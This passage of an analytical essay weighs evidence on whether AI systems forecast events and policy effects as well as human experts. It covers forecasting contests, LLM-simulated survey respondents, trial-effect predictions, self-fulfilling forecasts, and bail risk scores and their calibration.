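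FutureEval addresses much of this. Its Pros answer current questions, can talk to each other and have three days to think. Good Judgment cited their large lead over the bots as evidence for its side, but that lead had almost disappeared by the 2026 contests. Good Judgment could still argue that Metaculus's Pros are not its own superforecasters, and that 99 questions are too few. The spring result is compatible with anything from a human lead of almost 5 points to an AI lead of more than 2. A 5-point lead would mean that the bots gave about 67% when the Pros gave 70%, a difference most ministers would not notice.

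### Copying the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard get the market's price with each market question, and GPT-4.5 earned part of its 2025 score by mostly repeating that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 out of 122 were identical to them. Good Judgment asked whether the newer systems were doing the same thing in a more elaborate way.

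In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market price. Of these, 442 were clearly less accurate than the price. Two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, looked clearly more accurate, but Dominus estimated that about two would do so by luck in that many tests, and neither result held after correcting for this. Luck is a less convincing explanation for these two than it would be for unknown entries, because other people had already singled them out.

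This test put entrants at a disadvantage because it used the market's price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price entrants saw was ten days older and less accurate. But three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also did no better than the estimated score for copying the older price.

Simple systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. Dominus looked at the institute's own LLMs, which have no access to news, on a scale calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on this scale, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The LLMs scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored about 71 by copying the price.

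The superforecasters saw the same market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the systems' copying of prices can't show that people are better than machines. It does affect how far the results extend to other questions. If people are betting millions on the minister's bill, a system can give her an excellent forecast by reading the price. A market is unlikely to exist on whether the teachers in one district will refuse to collect phones. The best commercial systems search the news and would do better on that question than the institute's simple LLMs, but ForecastBench's market scores don't show by how much.

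The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. In September 2025, Good Judgment's superforecasters were certain that the bank would cut rates, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI system put it below 90%. The bank did cut rates. But it makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen, and a correct forecast of 100% rather than 92% on one of them is very little evidence of greater skill.

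### Distant events and AI's own progress

Most of the questions in these contests are short-term and clearly defined. ForecastBench asks about events up to ten years away, but it has so far scored mostly the questions that were due soonest. For half of its market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Good Judgment pointed out that one market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's own clients ask about emerging risks and situations with little data. No contest of this kind tests conditional forecasts well, but the minister deciding whether to ban phones needs to know what would follow if she did.

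Forecasting also requires someone to decide what to ask. Good Judgment reported in April 2026 that LLMs still wrote ambiguous questions and missed the politics that made a question useful. By October, the co-founder of Mantic, a British forecasting company, claimed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that the most advanced systems could write their own questions. Both companies have a commercial interest, and neither offered a test. Some questions are easy to write, such as whether parliament will pass a bill by 31 March. Asking whether a ban will work is harder, because someone must first decide what counts as working and by when.

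There is almost no evidence about how well AI systems forecast events years away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes a system from the company FutureSearch that read 16 websites in two minutes and after five minutes gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The reasons it gave sound sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for years. A forecaster at Mantic believes people still do better than machines over such periods, though he admits that nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

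It is hard to test an LLM on past events, for example by asking it in 2026 about 2016, because it has probably read about what happened, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work well. Articles it finds online can also give away the answer, even when the search is supposed to exclude later ones. For these reasons, *AI Forecasting in 2026* treats several earlier claims that LLMs had matched superforecasters as unreliable. The most careful of these studies reported scores of 0.108 for its system and 0.111 for the superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. It also ran a live test, but with only 64 questions and against market prices instead of superforecasters.

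Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has published forecasts of the same political events from experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems. The first version, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), has expert forecasts for only six main events and gives no accuracy scores yet. Forecasting these events tests political expertise more directly than forecasting the price of oil, but six events are too few to settle much.

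The best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even in short-term forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander. One failure he cites is their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, before the end of the year.

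Some experts don't find these errors strange. Events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, and since advances in AI tend to come together, many wrong forecasts may reflect a single large mistake. Others blame the method good forecasters usually use, which is to start from a base rate and adjust it a little. This works when the future resembles the past. On AI, people with one big idea about what more computing power would do have often been more accurate, although such people were the worse forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study. How pupils will use phones in 2032 depends partly on AI, so the minister's system may be least reliable on that question. Using more systems won't help much if they all start from the same base rates.

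### Is there a limit to how good forecasts can get?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in these forecasts comes from chance in the events themselves, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. They acknowledged that the prediction was not quite precise, because it was unclear how much to allow for small human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

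No contest so far has shown a clear AI lead over a team of trained people, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held. But it was barely tested while the bots were far behind, as they still were in mid-2025. If the prediction is right, the bots should now stay near the Pros' level even as LLMs improve. The bot team gained only one point between spring and summer 2026, which could reflect either a limit or a single noisy season during a steady climb.

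In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander considers whether AI will forecast far better than the best people. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models on sports and 6% more accurate on film revenues, which suggests there is little left to gain. Alexander replies that the sports figure looks small because leagues try to keep matches unpredictable. The market's improvement on the simple model was still half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%.

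A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues is better evidence about political forecasting than examples from sports or films, which have little bearing on parliaments. It found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters were evidently far from the limit of what was possible, but nobody could have known that from their scores alone. The best human scores may be just as poor a guide to what a better forecaster could do.

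The Pros in these contests also use LLMs. In an experiment with 991 people, those with an LLM assistant forecast 24% to 28% more accurately. A tie between Pros and bots is therefore partly a result for people using LLMs against LLMs working alone.

Premise 1 is only that expert systems will forecast *at least as well* as the best human experts, so it can be true without AI pulling ahead. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right about the limit, a minister who wanted to know whether her bill would pass by March would have no reason to prefer the human team for its accuracy. The team might charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so she could ask again every morning until the vote.

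## Predicting what a policy would do

The minister also needs to know how a phone ban would affect pupils, which is a separate question from whether her bill will pass by March. Premise 2 is that expert systems will predict such effects at least as well as the best human experts. LLMs already predict the results of many survey experiments about as well as groups of people do, and newer LLMs have predicted the size of effects in economic trials fairly closely. But researchers have tested them mostly on well-described experiments, and a law that applies to every school can work differently from a trial in some schools.

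### With a ban and because of a ban

Suppose a country has 200 schools and each head teacher decides whether to ban phones. Orderly schools ban them more often than disorderly ones. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | With a ban | Without a ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly schools | 80 schools, average score 61 | 20 schools, average score 60 | 1 |
| Disorderly schools | 20 schools, average score 41 | 80 schools, average score 40 | 1 |
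| All schools | 100 schools, average score 57 | 100 schools, average score 44 | 13 |

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome given that some event or policy occurs. A perfect conditional forecaster would expect an average score of 57 at a school with a phone ban and 44 at a school without one. A causal forecast predicts the treatment effect, the difference the ban itself makes. Here that is one point, assuming nothing else separates the schools. The other 12 points arise because orderly schools get better results anyway and are also more likely to ban phones. A minister who mistook the gap for the effect would expect thirteen times the real benefit, even though both forecasts were correct.

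Astral Codex Ten gives the example that voters may elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad. If it stays bad, a forecast of a weak economy under the Democrats will be correct, even though they did not cause the weakness. Prediction markets can't solve this problem, because they can pay out only on what people can observe, and nobody can observe the economy under the party that lost.

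One remedy is to split the question up, as the table does, and compare similar schools with each other. Ten yes-or-no facts about each school produce 1,024 kinds of school. Human forecasters could not work through them all, but an LLM could do so cheaply. At least one company already tries something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The method also corrects only for differences that somebody thought to include. If energetic head teachers ban phones and improve the teaching in the same year, and the head teacher's energy is not one of the ten facts, the system will attribute the effect of the better teaching to the ban.

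In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that LLMs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the conditional questions. The experts who later spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement. They thought LLMs were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and would not guess whether LLMs were better than an average intelligent person.

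Scoring a causal forecast requires knowing the true effect. The institute therefore plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, with and without a change to a single decision, and see the range of outcomes in each case. This could show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones. The result would help the minister only if the loss is about as large in real politics, which is plausible but untested.

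*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) has since measured what happened when American schools made pupils lock their phones in pouches. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. If scores rise from 50 to 53 in schools that adopt pouches and from 44 to 46 in schools that do not, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 point. The pouch schools' higher starting scores do not distort this estimate, as long as both groups would have improved by the same amount without the pouches.

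Phone use fell substantially, but Allcott and colleagues found average effects on test scores close to zero. Scores rose a little in high schools, especially in maths, and fell a little in middle schools. In the first year, disciplinary incidents increased and pupils felt worse. Later the disciplinary problems faded and the effect on well-being became positive. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers suggested that younger and more impulsive pupils may have replaced their phones with other ways of disrupting lessons. A system that predicted no effect on scores would have been right on average but would have missed the opposite results in high schools and middle schools. A forecast for the first year alone would have made the policy look worse for pupils than it turned out to be.

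### Asking simulated people

One way to predict a policy's effect is to have an LLM play the people it would affect. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this in a July 2026 study in *Nature*. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message and others do not, and everyone answers the same questions.

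The researchers gave GPT-4, an LLM from 2023, descriptions of imaginary Americans, including their age, education, ethnicity and party. It predicted how each would answer with and without the message. The difference between the average answers was the predicted treatment effect. These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results do not easily explain it.

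The team also tested predictions on 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower for these studies, which experts also found harder to predict, but were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

*Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, and that the human forecasts showed the same pattern. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. Suppose three leaflets raise parents' support for the ban by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a system predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, and the minister would correctly pick the third leaflet. But if the leaflet is worth printing only when it gains at least 5 points, the prediction would lead her to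 waste money printing it.

Exaggeration is easy to correct when it is regular. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed 156 of the effects, for which the correlation was 0.81. GPT-4's raw predictions had a mean squared error only 10% lower than predicting no effect every time. After the researchers rescaled each study's predictions using what they had learned from the other studies, the reduction was 66%. The raw predictions evidently contained useful information about which messages would work, but much of its value was lost until the researchers corrected the effect sizes.

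The same reanalysis makes some of GPT-4's successes look less impressive. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. An effect of 0.20 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile. On 58 of the 156 effects, the usual statistical test ruled out a gap of more than 0.20 SD between GPT-4's prediction and the human result. But a prediction of no effect would have passed the same test on 42 of those 58, and on 72 of all 156. The remaining 16 are better evidence, because a simulation in which the messages changed nobody's mind would be expected to produce fewer than two such passes.

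Dividing every prediction by two would not always help, because a simulation can also make an effect far too small. Shao and colleagues also had a much newer LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulate people who learn how many others support action on climate change. Real people's beliefs about what others think changed by 0.351 SD, but simulated people's beliefs changed by only 0.065 SD. The researchers singled out this result after seeing the data, so it deserves some caution.

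### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A government that wants to simulate a new policy has no real result to check against. It can only check whether the simulated people answer as real people do, which is a poor test of whether the simulation predicts the policy's effect. Suppose 50% of parents support a ban when they get no leaflet about it, and 52% when they get one. A simulation that gives 60% and 62% overstates support by 10 points but gets the leaflet's effect right. One that gives 50% and 57% looks more realistic because its figures are closer to the real ones, but it overstates the effect by 5 points.

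Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, three LLMs predicted individual answers with an average error of 24 to 26 points, nearly as good as the 23 to 24 points of two ordinary statistical models. But the LLMs' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models. The LLMs' estimates were hardly more accurate in countries where their simulated answers were more realistic.

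Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased the error in the predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations of LLM and outcome. In one case, the error for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs, rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which told the LLM to reason from people's values and beliefs to their actions, reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations, but choosing by realism would not reliably have selected it.

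Behaviour was the hardest thing to predict. Among real people, believing in climate change correlated only weakly with acting on it (0.11). Among people simulated by one LLM, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and as high as 0.75 with another, so the simulation exaggerated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. For the phone ban, an LLM could make the same error by predicting that pupils who agree with the ban in a survey will also leave their phones in the pouch.

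All three LLMs were small and older, and the statistical models had the advantage of learning from real answers, so the size of the gap may not apply to current systems. Whichever LLM it uses, a company that sells the minister simulated parents can show that they answer like real parents without showing that it can predict how a leaflet would affect real parents.

Matching a group's views is also easier than matching those of its members. Some researchers build "digital twins", AI models of particular people, but Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce those people's views. The economist Steve Bickley warns that simulations may miss the views of communities that appear little in online text. A longer-term danger, which Josef Brüderl, a professor in Munich, described to journalists, is that results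 from simulated people could end up in the data behind later simulations, whose results would then feed the next ones.

### Forecasting trials before the results are out

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked LLMs to predict effects directly, without simulating people. Before running a trial, economists often register a public plan that describes whom they will study, what they will do and what they will measure. Vivalt gave these plans to LLMs and asked for the size of each effect and a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. One question was how much a set of pricing offers would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something.

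Her main difficulty was making sure that the LLMs were forecasting results rather than remembering them. She used only studies whose results first appeared in 2026, and tested each LLM only on results published after its developer's stated knowledge cutoff. She then searched seminar abstracts, slides, academic CVs and news stories for earlier leaks, and excluded the whole paper if any of its results had leaked. The LLMs could not use the internet while forecasting, and she asked them to report any result they recalled. They reported none from the 39 papers that passed the earlier checks but some from papers she had excluded, which suggests that asking them can catch at least some leaks.

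After further checks that the questions matched the published results, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The newest LLM, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was eligible for 862 of them, from 21 papers published in May or later. The table compares it with simpler prediction methods.

| Method | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
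| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | not reported | not reported | 0.040 |
| Averages of earlier studies of the same policy, on an older set of trials | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The median error of 0.053 SD is small in terms of pupil rankings, about the distance between a pupil in the middle and one at the 52nd percentile, but many policies have effects no bigger than that. If the ban would raise scores by 0.03 SD, a forecast with the median error could easily predict a fall. Comparing Astra's forecasts with a prediction of "no effect" is therefore more informative than the error alone. Astra's mean squared error was lower than that prediction's by a little under half.

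Part of the remaining error comes from the trials. A trial with 300 pupils gives an imprecise estimate, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would miss the published figure. Vivalt could subtract this noise for 538 of the questions. On those, Astra's mean squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always predicting no effect.

The comparison with earlier studies is weaker than it looks in the table, because the older trials had larger effects, which left more room for large errors. After Vivalt rescaled those effects to the size of the newer ones, the mean squared error for the older trials fell from 0.095 to 0.035. Astra was still ahead, but its remaining lead could be due to chance.

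The forecasts were not badly exaggerated, unlike GPT-4's in the survey experiments. When Astra forecast that one effect would be 0.10 SD larger than another, the actual difference averaged about 0.09 SD. For five of the six LLMs, the ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 75% to 83%. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors, so a minister could use wide ranges to identify which effects to test in a trial before she legislates.

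### Are people any better?

Vivalt does not compare LLMs with human experts. Her results show that LLMs beat some simple rules, which premise 2 requires, but that is well short of matching the best people. She mentions AI systems' success on ForecastBench, but those questions are about events rather than the effects of policies. In her view, when there is no trial to rely on, AI forecasts need only improve on human ones. That is right, but testing whether they do requires giving people the same questions.

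The largest body of human forecasts suggests that experts can be outperformed. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, over 4,700 people made about 53,000 predictions of the findings of the first 100 projects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared these predictions with the results of the 66 projects that had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

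Some people also forecast consistently well across studies, much like the superforecasters of political events. DellaVigna and Vivalt improved the human forecasts by giving these people more weight and shrinking the predicted effects towards zero. The comparison with "the best human experts" in premise 2 should use forecasts of this kind, because the average professor would be too low a standard.

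Most direct comparisons between people and LLMs use GPT-4. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), 119 experts and GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people judge others. The correlation with the real effects was 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4's and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5's. This was a single experiment, but together with the *Nature* study it makes premise 2 quite believable for surveys and similar experiments. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones gave better results than either alone, so in 2023 human predictions still contained information that the LLM's lacked. Nobody seems to have shown whether adding human predictions would also improve those of an LLM like Astra.

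### Easy cases and hard ones

Registered trials may be easier to predict than the policies a minister has to decide on. A trial's plan states exactly who gets what, for how long, and how the researchers will measure the result. Vivalt found that forecasts were generally more accurate for trials with longer plans. She excluded most of her 14,103 possible questions because no single published number answered them. "What would a phone ban do to schools?" would have been excluded for the same reason.

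Some plans also included results from a pilot, a small first version of the trial. Three papers with pilot results supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so these three did not distort the mean squared error much. Excluding them raised the error from 0.021 to 0.023, while predicting the average of the other papers gave an error of 0.038. Still, 18 papers are a small sample for judging how well LLMs predict the effects of policies in general.

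An older test covered more trials but gave the LLM an easier task. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments, which study interventions in everyday settings such as workplaces and schools. For each one, GPT had to choose between the real conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The experiments were published between 2000 and 2024, so GPT's training data may have included information about many of them, though the researchers also checked recent ones separately.

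When the researchers repeated the questions, GPT was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. On that 18%, asking again would have produced the same wrong answer and made that answer look reliable. GPT did particularly badly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are often the subjects on which ministers disagree most.

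LLMs have also been worse at predicting whom an intervention works for than whether it works at all. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as phone pouches helping older pupils in maths while slightly harming younger ones. A minister who could predict that difference might ban phones only in high schools.

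### When a trial becomes a law

A trial shows what happens when some schools ban phones while the rest of the country carries on as before. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern from the past may break down when a government bases a policy on it, because people change their behaviour once they understand the new policy. This became known as the Lucas critique. One of his examples was that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers come to expect rising prices and ask for higher wages, so employers lose their reason to hire more people.

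Pupils and parents can adapt too. There is little money in selling a gadget that opens lockable pouches when only twenty schools use them, but somebody will sell one once every school does. Parents who tolerate a one-term trial may buy their child a smartwatch when the ban becomes permanent. The ban's effect could also grow when it covers every school. A pupil at a trial school misses messages from friends at other schools, but those friends would send fewer if their phones were locked away too.

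Lucas's solution was to model what people want and what limits them, and work out from that how they would respond. An LLM may be good at this, since it has read about many ways people have got round rules. But success at predicting trials can't show that it is, because even a perfect forecast of a trial misses whatever the trial didn't test. Of the 39 studies that passed Vivalt's first checks, 37 used random assignment. The other two, the study of phone pouches and one on limits on buying sugary drinks with American food aid, came closer to what a minister needs because they examined policies already in force. Human experts have no obvious way round the problem either, so it lowers confidence in everyone's predictions but doesn't show that people predict better than LLMs.

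### Predictions that change the outcome

Participants in a trial normally don't see a forecast of its results, but the ministry may publish a forecast about a policy, or somebody may leak it, and people may then act on it. Suppose a system forecasts what share of teachers will refuse to collect phones. Teachers are more willing to refuse if they expect colleagues to join them, so when the published forecast is p, the share who refuse is 0.10 + 0.6p. If the ministry publishes a forecast of 10%, publishing it makes it wrong, because 16% then refuse.

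The system can allow for this by looking for a forecast that is still right after everyone has read it. That requires p = 0.10 + 0.6p, which gives p = 25%. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists if people's reactions change with the forecast without sudden jumps. But even a perfectly accurate forecast can do harm by helping to cause the refusals it predicts. If the ministry publishes 25%, a quarter of teachers refuse, whereas only 10% would have refused if each had expected to be the only one.

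A useful forecast can also score badly. If a system warns that pupils in middle schools will become more disruptive, and the ministry prevents this by sending extra staff, the warning will look like a mistake. Judging it fairly requires estimating what would have happened without the extra staff, which is another causal question.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if published. If most teachers refuse only when they expect many others to, forecasts of 5% and 60% refusing might both prove exactly right. The system then can't choose between them on accuracy. The minister would much rather it published 5%, and the union might prefer 60%.

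## Whether better predictions make better decisions

Researchers have tested premise 3, that better predictions make better decisions, most thoroughly on bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. American courts make these decisions constantly and record who misses a court date or commits another crime. In a simulation, an algorithm did much better than New York's judges. But in the first randomised trial in a real court, judges decided no better with a risk score than without one.

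### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a defendant's trial is a month away, and the judge believes there is a 30% chance that he will rob someone if she lets him go home. That figure does not tell her what to do. She could wrongly jail a man who would have robbed nobody, or wrongly release one who then commits a robbery. Call the harm of the wrong detention D, the harm of the wrong release R and the chance of a robbery p. If she jails him, the expected harm is (1 − p) × D, because jail is a mistake only if he would have stayed out of trouble. If she releases him, it is p × R. Jailing him does less harm when p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

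p > D / (D + R)

If the judge thinks a robbery is four times as bad as a needless month in jail, her threshold for jailing the defendant is a 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, chance that he will commit a robbery. His predicted chance is 30%, so she jails him.

A survey of the public points to a very different threshold. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. According to The Appeal's *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, they thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. The typical answers were almost the same among people who had been jailed, or had a loved one jailed, as among people with experience of crime. If the harm of jail is proportional to the time spent there, a month is as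 bad as ten robberies. The threshold is then 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%, and the judge should release the same defendant on the same prediction.

The rule also treats jail as harmless to a man who would have committed the robbery. Stevenson and Mayson count his month in jail as a harm too, because the law forbids punishing people before trial. Jailing him is then right only if p × R is greater than D. With the survey's values, even a certain robbery would not justify the month in jail. They conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people who warrant detention. A more accurate tool might find a few defendants who are very likely to do something much worse.

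The survey's values are open to argument, because people may misjudge misfortunes they only imagine and because a robbery also frightens people other than its victim. But a court that jails people for weeks to prevent robberies relies on some other values, usually without stating them.

The minister can use the first rule too. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a phone ban would do pupils good. If imposing a useless ban is twice as bad as missing a useful one, she needs a probability above 67% and should leave the schools alone. If it is half as bad, 33% is enough and she should go ahead. No forecast can tell her which ratio is right. (Who should set it is a matter for premise 5.)

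### When the better forecaster gives worse advice

A judge with a 20% threshold makes the same decision whether the forecast risk is 30% or 90%, so a more accurate forecast helps her only if it moves a defendant across the threshold. A system with better forecasts can even lead to worse decisions. The table gives invented figures for three equally large groups of defendants.

| True risk | System A's forecast | System B's forecast |
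|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 24% | 17% | 24% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |

System A has the better (lower) Brier score. On average, its errors add 0.003 to the lowest possible score, and System B's add 0.013. But a judge who uses System A will wrongly release the middle group, whose true risk is above her threshold. With System B she decides correctly about everyone, because the middle group's true risk of 50% and System B's estimate of 70% lead to the same decision. A judge with a 60% threshold would do better with System A.

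Premise 3 holds if a system has all the judge's information and more, and gives the correct probabilities based on that information. Applying her threshold to its forecasts then cannot increase the harm she should expect, however she weighs the possible errors. But judges rarely have such a system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, point out that a judge may notice signs of remorse or a gang tattoo that no database records.

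### Outcomes that nobody sees

To compare an algorithm with judges, researchers need to know what each defendant would do if released. They can observe this only for the defendants whom a judge released, a problem called selective labels. One simple fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones of the same age, with the same charge and record, but this can mislead when judges also act on information missing from the data. Suppose a judge jails a man with a gang tattoo and releases a similar man without one. The second man's good behaviour is a poor guide to what the first would have done, so an algorithm that releases both will look safer than it is.

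Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. Courts there assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 17 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 do. Researchers can take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and use the algorithm to pick the 20 with the highest predicted risk to jail. If 9 of those 20 missed court, then 8 of the remaining 70 did. The algorithm would therefore release as many people as the strict judge, but 8 would miss court instead of 10. Because the lenient judge released all 90, the researchers know how each of them behaved and don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

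The method cannot cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these defendants were than the recorded data indicated.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a study of bail decisions, estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

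Much of the gain was available because judges handled the riskiest defendants badly. They released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor offences and jail low-risk defendants accused of serious ones. The extra people jailed by strict judges came from across the whole range of risk, instead of being the next riskiest after those jailed by lenient judges. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges outperformed them, much as Goldberg's formulas slightly outperformed the clinicians whose judgements they copied.

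A judge may knowingly release a high-risk defendant because jailing him would mean he lost his job or left his children with nobody to look after them. An algorithm that minimises missed court dates would then do better than her at something she was not trying to do. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because judges are legally required to consider only how defendants will behave before trial, whereas in sentencing they must also consider punishment and deterrence. The algorithm's gains also remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges favoured defendants with jobs or spouses. But judges deciding bail may still consider other things that the law does not tell them to.

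Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting how defendants would behave. Letting an algorithm decide in the situations where those mistakes occurred was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide every case depended on the court's goals. This is good evidence for letting algorithms make some bail decisions, but it isn't enough to support the five-premise argument.

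### How accurate the scores in use are

Kleinberg's algorithm combined many decision trees, each of which corrected the errors of the ones before it. Most courts that use risk scores use much simpler ones. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American score, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, with weights rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

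Researchers usually measure these tools by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who got into trouble had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. At 0.70, a tool gives the wrong person the higher score in about three pairs out of ten. For sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found values from 0.57 to 0.75.

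The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, but the threshold rule works only if the probabilities are correct. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, yet a judge with a 20% threshold would release everyone whose true risk was between 20% and 40%. A calibration check would reveal this error, but very few studies of these tools report one.

The share of correct predictions is easier to understand but can mislead. If only 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is right 95% of the time. This measure is more useful for comparing people and tools on the same cases. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people online. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They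 were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial score.

That narrow lead probably makes people look better at prediction than they are. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges don't, and people were considerably less accurate in studies without this feedback. But the participants saw only a few relevant facts, so the study did not measure what a judge would gain from meeting the defendant.

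### Calibrated for both groups, harsher on one

Even a calibrated score can be wrong more often about one group than another. Suppose a score labels people in two groups as high risk or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people reoffend, so the labels mean the same thing, but a larger share of group A is labeled high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
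| High risk | 60 people, 36 reoffend | 20 people, 12 reoffend |
| Low risk | 40 people, 8 reoffend | 80 people, 16 reoffend |
| Do not reoffend | 56 people | 72 people |
| Do not reoffend but have a high-risk label | 24 of the 56 (43%) | 8 of the 72 (11%) |

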